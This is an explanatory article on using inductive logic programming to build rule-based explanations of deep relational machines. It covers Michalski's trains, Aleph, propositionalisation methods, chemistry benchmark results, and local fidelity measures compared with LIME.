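# Explaining Neural Predictors with Logic Rules: Deep Relational Machines and Inductive Logic Programming

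## Logic rules, relational data and the problem of explaining a network

A neural network uses thousands or millions of numerical weights to make a prediction, and nobody can read the reason for it directly from the weights. One way to explain the predictions is to build a second, readable model that imitates them. Inductive logic programming (ILP), a branch of machine learning that learns logic rules from examples, can produce such models. It is especially well suited to deep relational machines, which are neural networks whose inputs are true-or-false statements defined in logic, because the rules and the network can share a vocabulary.

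Srinivasan, Vig and Bain (2019), in *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information*, argue for using a network to make predictions and a separate set of rules to explain them. Researchers in the 1980s took a similar approach to human skills, using machines to construct symbolic explanations of how people performed tasks they could not put into words. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that having two models is wasteful if the network predicts poorly or the rules explain badly.

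### Data that do not fit a table

Most machine-learning methods start from a table with one row per example and one column per attribute. Molecules fit such a table badly. They vary in their number of atoms, and the numbering of those atoms is arbitrary, so a column for "the element of atom 3" would mean something different in every row. Chemists are interested in patterns of bonds among several atoms, such as a six-carbon ring with a nitro group attached.

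Family trees raise the same difficulty. Whether Ann is Bob's grandmother depends on the parent who links them, and a table with a column for every possible link would grow with each birth. Cropper and Dumančić (2020) give an example from arithmetic in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*. A table needs n³ columns to represent the relation "A plus B equals C" for n numbers, while a logic program needs one line.

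The standard teaching example is a puzzle that Ryszard Michalski posed in 1983. Some trains run east and others west. The trains have different numbers of cars, and the cars differ in length, shape and load. The task is to find a rule that distinguishes the eastbound trains from the westbound ones. Five invented trains are enough to show how the logic works.

| Train | Direction | Cars |
|---|---|---|
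| t1 | east | a: short, closed; b: long, open |
| t2 | east | c: short, closed; d: short, open |
| t3 | east | e: long, open, triangular load |
| t4 | west | f: short, open; g: long, closed |
| t5 | west | h: long, open |

A *predicate* names a property of one thing or a relation among several. The statement `short(a)` means that car a is short, and `has_car(t1, a)` means that train t1 has car a. A *variable* stands for any object at all, and by convention it begins with a capital letter. A *rule*, or definite clause, joins one conclusion (its head) to a list of conditions (its body):

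`eastbound(T) ← has_car(T, C), short(C), closed(C)`

The arrow means "if" and the commas mean "and", so a train is eastbound if it has a car that is both short and closed. Repeating the variable C means that both conditions must hold for the same car. The rule therefore correctly excludes train t4, which has a short car and a closed car, but not one that is both. A table with one column for "has a short car" and another for "has a closed car" would give t4 the same entries as t1.

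*Background knowledge* is the information a learner has before it is given any labels. For the trains, this includes the cars, their properties and any definitions, such as "a long train has at least three cars". For molecules, it includes the atoms, the bonds and definitions of rings and functional groups. ILP systems usually make the closed-world assumption, which treats anything that is neither stated nor derivable as false.

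Background knowledge B and a set of rules H *entail* a statement e, written B ∪ H ⊨ e, when e is true in every situation where everything in B and H is true. For example, the rule above and the facts that t1 has car a, that a is short and that a is closed together entail `eastbound(t1)`.

### The learning task

An ILP problem consists of background knowledge B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻. The goal is a set of rules H such that

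- B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺, and
- B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻.

The rule about short, closed cars meets the second requirement on the five trains but fails the first, because it misses t3. Dropping the condition `closed(C)` doesn't help, because the rule still misses t3 and now wrongly covers t4. A solution needs another rule that covers t3. Real data contain errors, and often no set of rules meets both requirements, so most systems try to cover as many positive and as few negative examples as they can.

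The difficulty lies in the number of candidate rules, which is infinite unless someone restricts it. ILP systems bring order to the search by ranking rules from general to specific, usually with a test called *θ-subsumption*. Treat a rule as a set containing its head and its conditions. Rule R₁ θ-subsumes rule R₂ if some substitution θ, a replacement of variables by other terms, makes R₁ a subset of R₂, that is, R₁θ ⊆ R₂. Take these two:

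- R₁: `eastbound(T) ← has_car(T, C), short(C)`
- R₂: `eastbound(X) ← has_car(X, Y), short(Y), closed(Y)`

Replacing T with X and C with Y turns R₁ into part of R₂. So R₁ is more general and covers every train that R₂ covers.

A computer can always finish a θ-subsumption test, though it may take long (the problem is NP-complete), whereas no procedure can decide in every case whether one clause entails another. However, θ-subsumption misses some cases where one recursive rule (a rule that refers to itself) is more general than another. *Generalization of Clauses under Implication* starts from this limitation. Rules that classify trains or molecules from background predicates are not recursive, so the limitation matters little for them.

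A user also restricts the form of the rules, most often with *mode declarations*. For the trains they might include:

`modeh(1, eastbound(+train))`
`modeb(*, has_car(+train, -car))`
`modeb(*, short(+car))`

The `modeh` line gives the permitted head, and the `modeb` lines give the permitted conditions. A plus sign marks an argument that must already occur in the rule, and a minus sign marks one that the condition may introduce. These declarations rule out `eastbound(T) ← short(C)`, because nothing connects car C to train T. The first entry in a declaration limits how often it may be used, and an asterisk means there is no limit. A sensible limit for a `parent` predicate is two, since nobody has more than two parents.

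### The bottom clause and one cycle of Aleph

Stephen Muggleton's system Progol (1995) added an idea that much later work has adopted: use a single example to bound the search. The *bottom clause* of an example is the most specific rule, within the permitted language, that covers it. For t1 it is

`eastbound(T) ← has_car(T, C), short(C), closed(C), has_car(T, D), long(D), open(D)`

The bottom clause contains everything that the background knowledge implies about the example. In an illustration by Cropper and Dumančić, the example is a red square, and under the background rules, every square is a rectangle and every rectangle is a polygon. The bottom clause therefore lists red, square, rectangle and polygon, although the last two follow only from the rules. Without restrictions, a bottom clause can be infinitely long, which is another reason to use mode declarations.

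Every rule worth considering that covers t1 generalises t1's bottom clause. A rule about triangular loads cannot cover t1, so the search can skip it. Six conditions allow at most 2⁶ = 64 selections, and the mode declarations exclude many of those.

Aleph, a system by Ashwin Srinivasan that builds on Progol, works through the examples in a cycle. It picks a positive example, say t1, and constructs the bottom clause shown above. It then starts from the most general rule, which classifies every train as eastbound, and adds conditions from the bottom clause, trying shorter rules before longer ones. By default, it scores a rule as P − N, the number of positive examples the rule covers minus the number of negative ones.

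| Conditions on a car C of train T | Eastbound covered | Westbound covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| `short(C)` | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| `closed(C)` | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| `short(C), closed(C)` | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Neither condition raises the score by itself, so a search that took only improving steps would have stopped at the top line. Aleph enumerates systematically and so reaches the pair. No other selection from the bottom clause scores higher, so Aleph keeps this rule, removes t1 and t2 from the positive examples, and begins again with t3. The bottom clause of t3 includes a long, open car with a triangular load, and the best generalisation is `eastbound(T) ← has_car(T, C), triangle_load(C)`, which covers t3 and neither of the westbound trains. No positive examples remain, so the two rules together are the answer.

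Only one train supports the second rule, which is weak evidence. Aleph allows such rules because, by default, a rule needs to cover only one positive example. Aleph has many settings like this, and they matter a good deal. Srinivasan and Ramakrishnan (2011), in *Parameter Screening and Optimisation for ILP using Designed Experiments*, looked at 100 experimental studies from the field's main conference between 1998 and 2008 and found none that had systematically checked which settings affected the result. Aleph also learns one rule at a time, so it may miss the best combination of rules. It struggles with recursion and cannot invent a predicate that the background knowledge lacks.

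### Accuracy and fidelity

When rules are used to explain a network, accuracy and fidelity measure different things. *Accuracy* is the share of examples on which a model's prediction matches the true label. *Fidelity* is the share on which a readable model, the *surrogate*, matches the network's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct.

Suppose a network misclassifies three trains out of ten and a rule reproduces all ten of its answers. The rule has 100% fidelity to the network and 70% accuracy. It explains the network better than a perfectly accurate rule would, because a perfectly accurate rule would disagree with the network on the three misclassified trains, where an explanation is most interesting.

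With two classes, fidelity and accuracy constrain each other only loosely. If the network has accuracy a and the surrogate has fidelity f on the same examples, the surrogate's own accuracy can lie between |a + f − 1| and 1 − |a − f|. If the network is right 70% of the time and the surrogate has 90% fidelity, the surrogate is right between 60% and 80% of the time. High fidelity is therefore no evidence that a rule is true of the world. On the carcinogenesis data described below, Srinivasan and colleagues trained a network with low accuracy and still found rules that matched its predictions closely.

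Both measures require examples that were not used in training. In *ten-fold cross-validation* the experimenter divides the data into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, repeats this so that each part is the test set once, and averages the results. The method makes good use of small data sets, but the test sets are small too. With 188 compounds, each part holds about 19, so a single compound changes the accuracy of a round by about five percentage points.

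Tuning on the test part can bias the estimate, because the experimenter then picks settings that happen to suit that part. Srinivasan and Ramakrishnan avoided this by choosing Aleph's settings on a validation set from the nine training parts. The procedure for fidelity is much the same. Srinivasan, Vig and Bain train a network on nine parts and then, for each example in the tenth, look for rules that match the network's predictions on similar training examples.

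### Seven benchmarks

Much of the evidence on explaining deep relational machines comes from seven biochemical data sets, all of them long in use in ILP.

The mutagenesis set (Mut188) concerns chemicals that cause mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. According to *Literature Review* (2022), a survey of graph methods in chemistry, it has 188 aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds, averaging 26 atoms and about 28 bonds. Of these, 125 are highly mutagenic and 63 have little or no effect, so a model that always predicted "highly mutagenic" would be 66.5% accurate. The compounds come from a collection of 230, and *Propositionalization and Embeddings* (2020) uses the remaining 42 as a separate data set.

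The carcinogenesis set (Canc330) contains chemically diverse compounds, and the task is to predict whether a compound causes cancer in rodents. DssTox concerns toxicity.

The other four sets compare variants of tacrine, an Alzheimer's drug. Each example is a pair of variants, labelled positive if the first is better than the second on a given property (Di Mauro and Esposito, 2013, *Ensemble Relational Learning based on Selective Propositionalization*). All the variants share one molecular template and differ only in the groups attached to it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore call these sets "quasi-relational", and success on them is weaker evidence that a method can handle freely varying structures.

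| Benchmark | Prediction | Examples | Aleph, default settings | Aleph, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mut188 | compound is mutagenic | 188 | 84.6% | 88.3% |
| Canc330 | compound is carcinogenic | 330 | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| DssTox | compound is toxic | about 600 | 64.7% | 73.1% |
| Amine | first drug better inhibits amine re-uptake | about 700 | 71.4% | 80.2% |
| Choline | first drug better inhibits acetylcholinesterase | about 1,300 | 52.7% | 77.4% |
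| Scop | first drug better reverses scopolamine-induced memory loss | about 600 | 55.1% | 67.4% |
| Toxic | first drug is less toxic | about 900 | 79.2% | 87.2% |

The accuracies are ten-fold cross-validation estimates by Srinivasan and Ramakrishnan, who call Choline "Acetyl" and Scop "Memory". All seven data sets are very small by deep learning standards. Their approximate sizes follow from the standard errors of the accuracies, since an accuracy p on n examples has a standard error of roughly √(p(1 − p)/n).

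Tuning raised Aleph's accuracy on Choline by almost 25 points, more than the difference between many competing methods. It can also determine whether one system outperforms another. Over eight data sets (these seven and the 42 leftover nitro compounds), tuned Aleph was significantly more accurate than TopLog, a rival ILP system run on its default settings. After Srinivasan and Ramakrishnan tuned TopLog too, the difference was no longer significant.

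Background knowledge has a similar influence. Tuned Aleph reached 80.3% accuracy on Mut188 using only atoms, bonds and partial charges. It reached 88.3% when it also had ring structures, three-dimensional positions and chemical properties that experts had linked to mutagenicity. On Canc330, the fuller background knowledge raised accuracy from 51.0% to 59.1%. That knowledge includes the results of short-term laboratory tests for genetic damage, so a rule for this benchmark may depend on how a compound behaved in an earlier test and not on its structure. Two versions of DssTox exist under the same name with slightly different background knowledge, and tuned Aleph scored 73.1% on one and 63.1% on the other.

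## Relational features and the networks built on them

*Propositionalisation* turns relational examples of any size into lists of true-or-false values, all of the same length. A deep relational machine takes such a list as input. Neither the network nor a rule that explains it in terms of its inputs can use information missing from the list.

### From a train to a vector

A *relational feature* assigns true or false to each example. Its definition is a rule whose body is a conjunction of background predicates. Four possible features of trains are:

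`F1(T) ← has_car(T, C), short(C)`
`F2(T) ← has_car(T, C), closed(C)`
`F3(T) ← has_car(T, C), short(C), closed(C)`
`F4(T) ← has_car(T, C), triangle_load(C)`

A feature is true if at least one car of train T meets all the conditions in the body. Otherwise the closed-world assumption makes it false. With d features in a fixed order, the *feature vector* of an example x is

FV(x) = (F₁(x), F₂(x), …, F_d(x)),

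where each entry is 1 for true and 0 for false.

Two of the five invented trains show the conversion. Train t1 has a short, closed car (a) and a long, open car (b). Train t4 has a short, open car (f) and a long, closed car (g).

| Feature | t1 (east) | t4 (west) |
|---|---|---|
| F1: has a short car | 1, because of a | 1, because of f |
| F2: has a closed car | 1, because of a | 1, because of g |
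| F3: has a car that is both short and closed | 1, because of a | 0 |
| F4: has a car with a triangular load | 0 | 0 |

The vector of t1 is (1, 1, 1, 0) and that of t4 is (1, 1, 0, 0). The vectors record that a suitable car exists but not which car it is. Without F3 the two trains would have identical vectors, and no amount of training could make a network treat them differently. In logical terms, the implication

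∃C [short(C) ∧ closed(C)] ⇒ ∃C short(C) ∧ ∃D closed(D)

holds from left to right but not from right to left. Splitting a rule into features is harmless only if the pieces share no variable apart from the train itself.

When Srinivasan and colleagues introduce relational features, they split the rule "eastbound if some car is short and closed" into F1 (some car is short) and F2 (some car is closed), then rewrite it as "eastbound if F1 and F2". The rewritten rule is weaker and wrongly covers train t4. *Inclusion of Symbolic Domain-Knowledge into Deep Neural Networks* (Dash, 2022), a doctoral thesis that Srinivasan supervised, lists this problem among the main limitations of deep relational machines. A hidden unit can compute "F1 and F2", but it cannot determine whether the same car made both true. If that distinction matters, the inputs must include F3 (some car is both short and closed).

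LINUS, the first propositionalisation system, dates from the early 1990s and accepted only rules in which every variable in the body also appears in the head. This excludes `has_car(T, C)` and therefore all four features above. Its successor, DINUS, allowed a new variable if it could have only one value, as "the first car of the train" would. A third system, SINUS, removed the restriction, which makes the number of possible features enormous. For the chemical data in Dash's thesis, features with no more than three conditions can number in the tens or hundreds of thousands, more than the available hardware could handle as inputs. The main methods differ in how they choose among the possible features.

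### Features from induced rules

Lodhi, who introduced the term "deep relational machine" in 2013, used an ILP system to learn rules from the labelled examples and took these rules as the features. Further layers are *restricted Boltzmann machines*, two-layer networks that learn without labels. One layer holds the input, and the other learns a code from which the machine can approximately reconstruct the input. This code is the input to the next machine in the stack.

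The features come from rules that already help to separate the classes, so the network starts with relevant inputs. But patterns that the ILP search misses never reach the network. Lodhi tested the method on data about protein folds, toxic compounds and mutagenic compounds. It reached 90% accuracy on Mut188, compared with 88% for tuned Aleph, and 66% on DssTox, compared with 73% for tuned Aleph.

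### Features from bottom clauses

The system CILP++ skips the search for rules. França, Zaverucha and Garcez (2013), in *Fast Relational Learning using Bottom Clause Propositionalization with Artificial Neural Networks*, construct a bottom clause for every example, negative ones included, and make each distinct condition an input of the network. They illustrate this with the relation "mother-in-law". The positive example is a woman paired with her daughter's husband, and the negative example is that daughter paired with another woman's husband. The two bottom clauses are:

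`mother_in_law(A, B) ← mother(A, C), wife(C, B)`
`¬mother_in_law(A, B) ← wife(A, C)`

They contain three distinct conditions, `mother(A, C)`, `wife(C, B)` and `wife(A, C)`, so the network has three inputs. The positive example becomes (1, 1, 0) and the negative one (0, 0, 1). A shared naming scheme for variables keeps the conditions comparable across examples.

The network has one hidden layer, whereas a deep relational machine has at least two. Its initial weights can encode some of the bottom clauses, with one hidden unit for each encoded clause that becomes active when all the clause's conditions hold. Ordinary training then adjusts the weights. The table compares Aleph with the version of CILP++ that encodes 2.5% of the training examples in this way. KRK is a set of chess endgame positions, and in UW-CSE the task is to predict which professor advises which student.

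| Data set | Aleph accuracy | CILP++ accuracy | Aleph time | CILP++ time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mut188 | 80.9% | 91.7% | 8 min | 11 min |
| KRK | 99.6% | 98.3% | 11 min | 5 min |
| UW-CSE | 84.9% | 66.2% | 46 min | 9 min |
| Amine | 78.7% | 79.0% | 1 h 31 min | 1 h 24 min |
| Choline | 69.5% | 63.6% | 8 h 6 min | 4 h 20 min |
| Scop | 68.6% | 60.4% | 3 h 48 min | 1 h 42 min |
| Toxic | 80.5% | 79.9% | 6 h 2 min | 3 h 5 min |

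França and colleagues call the accuracies comparable, which is generous, since CILP++ was significantly better on one data set and significantly worse on four. The gain on Mut188 is also partly due to Aleph's settings, because tuned Aleph reached 88.3% there in Srinivasan and Ramakrishnan's experiments. CILP++ has a clearer advantage in speed. It was faster on six of the seven data sets, often by a factor of about two. On UW-CSE the bottom clauses grew so long that França and colleagues had to cut them off after one round of adding conditions, which lost much information.

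Features that suit one kind of learner may not suit another. França and colleagues also tried RSD, an older system that builds each feature from several conditions. On Mut188, a neural network reached 89.2% accuracy with bottom-clause features and only 67.6% with RSD's. A decision tree did about equally well with either, at 85.4% and 87.8%.

These inputs are poorly suited to explanations because a rule extracted from the trained network could contain conditions that mean nothing alone. For example, `wife(C, B)` has no truth value by itself, because `mother(A, C)`, a separate input, determines what C refers to.

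França, Zaverucha and Garcez (2015), in *Neural Relational Learning Through Semi-Propositionalization of Bottom Clauses*, repair this by grouping conditions. They call a variable *local* if it appears only in the body of a rule. Two conditions belong to the same group if they share a local variable, or if a chain of shared local variables connects them. Consider the clause

`mother_in_law(A, B) ← parent(A, C), wife(A, D), wife(C, B), brother(B, D)`

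C and D are local. C connects the first condition with the third, and D connects the second with the fourth, so the four inputs become two: "A is a parent of B's wife" and "A is the wife of B's brother".

Each is a complete relational feature. This *semi-propositionalisation* also solves the problem of the short, closed car. Applying it to the bottom clause of t1 produces the features "has a short, closed car" and "has a long, open car".

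The drawback is that groups cannot be split into smaller features. If car a also carried a triangular load, the feature would be "has a short, closed car with a triangular load", and the more general "has a short, closed car" would be missing unless it came from another train. The problem would be worse for molecules described atom by atom. Each bond shares an atom with the next, so the chain of local variables could run through the entire molecule and produce a single huge feature.

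França and colleagues tested the grouping only on the four Alzheimer's data sets, with their fixed template. Accuracy rose by just under three points on Amine, Choline and Scop and stayed level on Toxic. The number of features fell by a third on Scop, from 856 to 567, but hardly at all on Amine. The gains are weak evidence that grouping improves accuracy, because the ungrouped method's own score on Scop differed by more than that between experiments, from 60.4% in 2013 to 67.4% in 2015.

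### Saving time by sampling examples

Constructing a bottom clause for every example takes time and memory. In *Towards Robust Neurosymbolic Relational Learning*, Luca, Paes and colleagues (2025) tested whether a random sample of the training examples would be enough. They used the grouped features, a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, and samples of 1% to 50%. For each data set, they chose the sampling rate that worked best on validation data and measured performance on a separate test set.

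Their measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC ROC), the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Data set | What the network predicts | Sample | AUC ROC, sample | AUC ROC, all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | which actor worked for which director | 50% | 0.807 | 0.822 |
| UW-CSE | which professor advises which student | 50% | 0.483 | 0.394 |
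| Cora | whether two venues are the same conference | 5% | 0.538 | 0.649 |
| Yeast | the class of a protein | 40% | 0.555 | 0.841 |
| NELL Sports | which sport a team plays | 40% | 0.675 | 0.814 |
| NELL Finances | the economic sector of a company | 50% | 0.565 | 0.803 |

Luca and colleagues conclude that sampling is competitive in most cases. The table supports this for IMDB. On UW-CSE, the sampled network beat the full one, but both were worse than guessing. The sampled network had nonetheless scored 0.910 on the validation data. On Yeast, sampling removed most of the network's ability to tell the classes apart, and it also greatly reduced that ability on both NELL sets.

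Sampling saves little time where it does not hurt performance. Constructing all the bottom clauses takes less than a second for IMDB but almost two hours for NELL Sports. A 40% sample cuts the NELL Sports time to 37 minutes, but the AUC ROC falls by 0.14. The cause of the performance losses is also unclear, since a sampled network has both fewer features and fewer examples to learn from.

### Drawing features at random

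Srinivasan, Vig and Bain use a method that Vig and colleagues introduced in 2018 while evaluating embeddings (numerical representations of relational data). It draws features at random from the space that bottom clauses define. One draw works as follows:

1. Pick a training example at random.
2. Construct its bottom clause, up to a set depth.
3. Pick some of the clause's conditions at random, within the permitted language, and make them the body of a new feature.
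4. Reject the feature if it is equivalent to one already drawn, and otherwise keep it.

Suppose the first draw picks t1 and produces "has a short car". The second picks t2, which has two short cars, and produces

`F(T) ← has_car(T, C), short(C), has_car(T, D), short(D)`

C and D can be the same car, so this does not mean "has two short cars". Replacing D with C turns the new feature into the old one, and the new feature contains the old one. Each therefore θ-subsumes the other, and the procedure rejects the new feature as redundant. The test misses duplicates that depend on background knowledge. If every square is a rectangle, then "has a square car" and "has a square, rectangular car" are true of the same trains, but the test treats them as different.

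Every feature drawn in this way can have a meaning of its own, unlike the single conditions in CILP++, and some will contain shared variables, as F3 does. Because the features are drawn without using the labels, unlike Lodhi's, many will be useless, and the network has to learn to ignore them. Whether an important combination is among the inputs depends partly on chance, and Srinivasan and colleagues allow up to 10,000 draws to make its inclusion more likely.

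### Accuracy on the seven benchmarks

The networks that Srinivasan and colleagues built on these features have a wide input and very narrow layers after it. The layers are fully connected and made of *rectified linear units*, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. During training, *dropout* switches off randomly chosen units so that the network does not rely on any one of them. The researchers chose the number of layers and units using a validation set taken from the training data. The table gives the average sizes and the ten-fold cross-validated accuracies. The last column gives the better of two earlier results, one from tuned Aleph and one from a statistical method that Saha and colleagues published in 2012.

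| Benchmark | Inputs | Hidden layers | Units per layer | Network accuracy | Best earlier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mut188 | 7,100 | 3 | 15 | 91% | 88% |
| Canc330 | 5,400 | 3 | 6 | 68% | 60% |
| DssTox | 200 | 4 | 6 | 70% | 73% |
| Amine | 2,200 | 3 | 12 | 89% | 81% |
| Choline | 2,500 | 3 | 6 | 81% | 77% |
| Scop | 2,400 | 4 | 13 | 82% | 72% |
| Toxic | 2,300 | 3 | 14 | 93% | 87% |

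The network was more accurate on six of the seven benchmarks, by as much as ten points on Scop. Srinivasan and colleagues compared it with each of the two earlier methods using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the direction and relative size of the differences. Both comparisons were significant at the 5% level. Seven pairs is close to the fewest this test can work with, and four of them concern variants of the same drug, so the pairs are not fully independent.

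The differences on individual data sets should also be read with some caution. The three-point gain on Mut188 amounts to about six compounds. On DssTox the network was three points worse, but it had far fewer inputs there than elsewhere. DssTox also exists in two versions, and tuned Aleph's results on them differ by ten points.

These networks perform well on Mut188 even though the first hidden layer has about 106,500 weights (7,100 × 15) and each round of cross-validation trains on only about 169 compounds. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the good results to the domain knowledge in the features, but they acknowledge that their experiment does not establish this. They did not train a network without relational features for comparison.

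### A test on 73 cancer-screening data sets

Dash's thesis comes closer to testing that explanation. Its experiments extend a 2018 study by Dash, Srinivasan and colleagues, and use 73 data sets from the US National Cancer Institute with about 220,000 compounds in total. The task is to predict whether a compound halves the growth of tumour cells. The data sets average about 3,000 compounds, many more than most of the seven benchmarks contain.

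Dash trained two deep relational machines on each data set. One had features built only from facts about bonds. The other's features also used about 100 relations from background knowledge, including detailed hierarchies of functional groups and rings, and predicates for fused or connected structures. PharmaDM, a biotechnology company, developed the definitions of these relations for industrial use, and they remain proprietary, so the experiment is hard to repeat exactly. Both networks used randomly drawn features, about 3,800 on average. Dash trained on 70% of each data set and tested on the other 30%.

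The network with background knowledge was more accurate on 71 of the 73 data sets (p < 0.001). This is strong evidence that the definitions help, even though the comparisons are probably not independent, since a screening programme can test the same compound on many kinds of tumour cell. It is less certain how much of the benefit comes from the chemical knowledge itself. Dash limited features to three conditions, so a feature built only from bond facts can describe at most three bonds, too few for a six-membered ring. With the background knowledge, one condition can describe the whole ring. Longer features built from plain bonds might have made up some of the difference.

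On 68 data sets, the deep relational machines were also more accurate than lifted relational neural networks, which use weighted logic rules as templates for a network. Dash treats this result with caution because the lifted networks had only a few ring definitions. On 69 data sets, the deep relational machines outperformed networks that used the single conditions of bottom clauses, as in CILP++. Those networks needed between 18,000 and 52,000 inputs.

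### Searching for better features

Dash also tried to improve on purely random draws. The thesis treats feature selection as a game of hide-and-seek in which a good feature is hidden in one of n boxes. Let hₖ be the probability that it is in box k and sₖ the probability that the searcher opens box k on any given try. If the feature is in box k, the searcher needs 1/sₖ tries on average, the last of which succeeds. The expected number of misses is therefore

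E = Σₖ hₖ/sₖ − 1.

The average number of misses is lowest when sₖ, the probability of opening box k, is proportional to √hₖ, where hₖ is the chance that the box contains the feature. Making sₖ proportional to hₖ itself gives n − 1 misses on average, the same as opening boxes with equal probability. With two boxes and chances of 0.9 and 0.1, this proportional strategy misses once on average, while the optimal one opens the boxes with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 and misses 0.6 times. The optimal strategy opens the unlikely box more often than in proportion to its chance because a searcher who rarely opens it can miss many times when the feature is there.

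The probabilities hₖ are unknown in practice, so Dash used a simpler procedure that draws features uniformly in small batches and keeps a good one from each. If a proportion p of all features is good, a batch of at least log(1 − α)/log(1 − p) features contains a good one with probability at least α. Dash counted the top half of features as good (p = 0.5) and chose α = 0.95, which gives batches of five. A feature's score is (P + 1)/(P + N + 2), where P and N are the numbers of positive and negative examples for which it is true.

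The selected features helped when there were few of them. With 100 inputs, the resulting network was more accurate than one with purely random features on 50 data sets and less accurate on 14. With 2,500 inputs, it was more accurate on 50 and less accurate on 21. At about 3,800 inputs, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.22). Dash suggests that a large random set is varied enough for the hidden layers to build good combinations themselves. Selection also takes a lot of computation, as choosing 4,000 features requires more than 17,000 draws, even before the procedure discards duplicates.

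However, hidden layers cannot make up for every weakness in the inputs. When Dash restricted the features to a narrower class of "simple" ones, accuracy dropped considerably. In logic, simple features can be combined into any of the more complex ones, but the combination may require two conditions to refer to the same object. A hidden unit combines only ones and zeros, so it cannot impose that requirement.

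### Keeping the structure as a graph

One way to avoid the loss is to represent each example as a graph instead of flattening it into a vector. A *graph neural network* takes a graph as input and repeatedly updates the numbers attached to each node using those of its neighbours. For a molecule, the obvious graph has atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. But an edge joins only two atoms, so relations among several atoms, such as membership of the same ring, are hard to represent.

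Dash's thesis proposes two solutions. The simpler one adds labels to each atom for the relations it takes part in. The more thorough one, BotGNN, converts the whole bottom clause of each example into a graph and trains a graph neural network on it. Such a graph can record that "short" and "closed" describe the same car. Dash reports that background knowledge also improved the predictions of these networks. But the networks no longer take a list of separately defined features as input, and the method of Srinivasan and colleagues builds its explanatory rules from such a list.

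## What it means for a rule to explain one prediction

In one round of cross-validation on the carcinogenesis data, Srinivasan and colleagues trained a network with 2,196 inputs. For one test compound, 397 of these inputs were true, and the network correctly classified the compound as carcinogenic. A list of 397 true statements would not help anyone understand why, so the researchers offered a rule with five conditions. Whether that rule explains the prediction depends on how we define an explanation.

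### Explanation by entailment

Let a be an example and c the class that the network predicts for it. A set of rules H is a *logical explanation* of the statement "a has class c" if H and the background knowledge B together entail it:

B ∪ H ⊨ Class(a, c)

This definition resembles the deductive-nomological model in the philosophy of science, in which we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* credits Carl Hempel with the model's most influential statement. For a network's prediction, the rule serves as the law, and the example's feature values are the particular facts.

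Entailment alone is very easy to achieve. H could simply be the statement Class(a, c), which entails itself. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid this by considering only rules whose conditions are relational features, but that leaves a larger problem. Call a feature *active* for a if it is true of a, and let F₁ to F_k be all the active features. The rule

Class(x, c) ← F₁(x), F₂(x), …, F_k(x)

always qualifies, because a satisfies every condition. It is the counterpart of the bottom clause, and removing conditions from it leaves a rule that still covers a. Every non-empty selection of active features is therefore a logical explanation, which makes 2ᵏ − 1 of them. With 397 active features, that is about 3 × 10¹¹⁹.

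The construction works for either class. If the network had predicted the opposite class, a rule with the same conditions and that class in its head would also have qualified.

Philosophers including Henry Kyburg found a similar weakness in Hempel's model. In one example, someone hexes a spoonful of salt by waving their hands over it, then drops it into water. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so one can validly deduce that this salt will dissolve, but the hex doesn't affect whether it dissolves. A list of 397 active features probably contains many equally irrelevant conditions.

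In a 2018 version of their paper, Srinivasan and colleagues treat entailment as necessary for a good explanation, unlike the statistician I. J. Good, who considered it neither necessary nor sufficient. A good rule should also agree with the network's predictions on similar examples. If several rules agree equally well, the choice among them follows an expert's relevance ordering.

### Local surrogates

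The idea of testing a surrogate on similar examples comes from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method designed for any classifier (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). LIME builds a new surrogate for each prediction because a simple surrogate may be accurate enough close to one example. A surrogate that imitates a complicated model everywhere may be as hard to read as the model.

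Suppose the classifier sorts documents by topic. LIME makes thousands of copies of the document in question, deletes random words from each copy, and records the classifier's output for every copy. It then fits a linear model that gives each word a weight for or against the predicted topic. In symbols, if f is the classifier and x the document, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

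Here z is an altered copy and z′ is the list of zeros and ones that records which words z kept. The factor π(z) shrinks as z becomes less similar to x, so closer copies get more weight. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, and in the text experiments it rules out surrogates with more than a set number of words.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a quirk of the data set that could not be detected from its accuracy on similar data.

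A surrogate can express only what its vocabulary allows. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME describes an image by which patches are present, so it cannot express a colour that covers the whole picture. The problem is smaller for a deep relational machine because its inputs already have readable definitions. Srinivasan and colleagues use those inputs as the conditions of their rules, so every condition is something the network could have used.

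### Neighbours and fidelity

The *Hamming distance* between two feature vectors is the number of positions at which they differ. The neighbourhood of a contains the examples within a set distance, which is 5 or 10 in the experiments:

Nbd(a) = {x : Hamming distance between FV(a) and FV(x) ≤ k}

Srinivasan and colleagues chose Hamming distance because Euclidean distance is known to behave badly in many dimensions. But for vectors of zeros and ones, both measures put the neighbours in the same order, because the Euclidean distance is the square root of the Hamming distance.

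The network's predictions divide the neighbourhood into two sets. E⁺ contains the neighbours that the network assigns to class c, the class it predicted for a, and E⁻ contains the others. The fidelity of a rule for class c is

fidelity = (neighbours in E⁺ that the rule covers + neighbours in E⁻ that it does not cover) / all neighbours

Unlike LIME, the formula gives every neighbour the same weight, however near or far it is.

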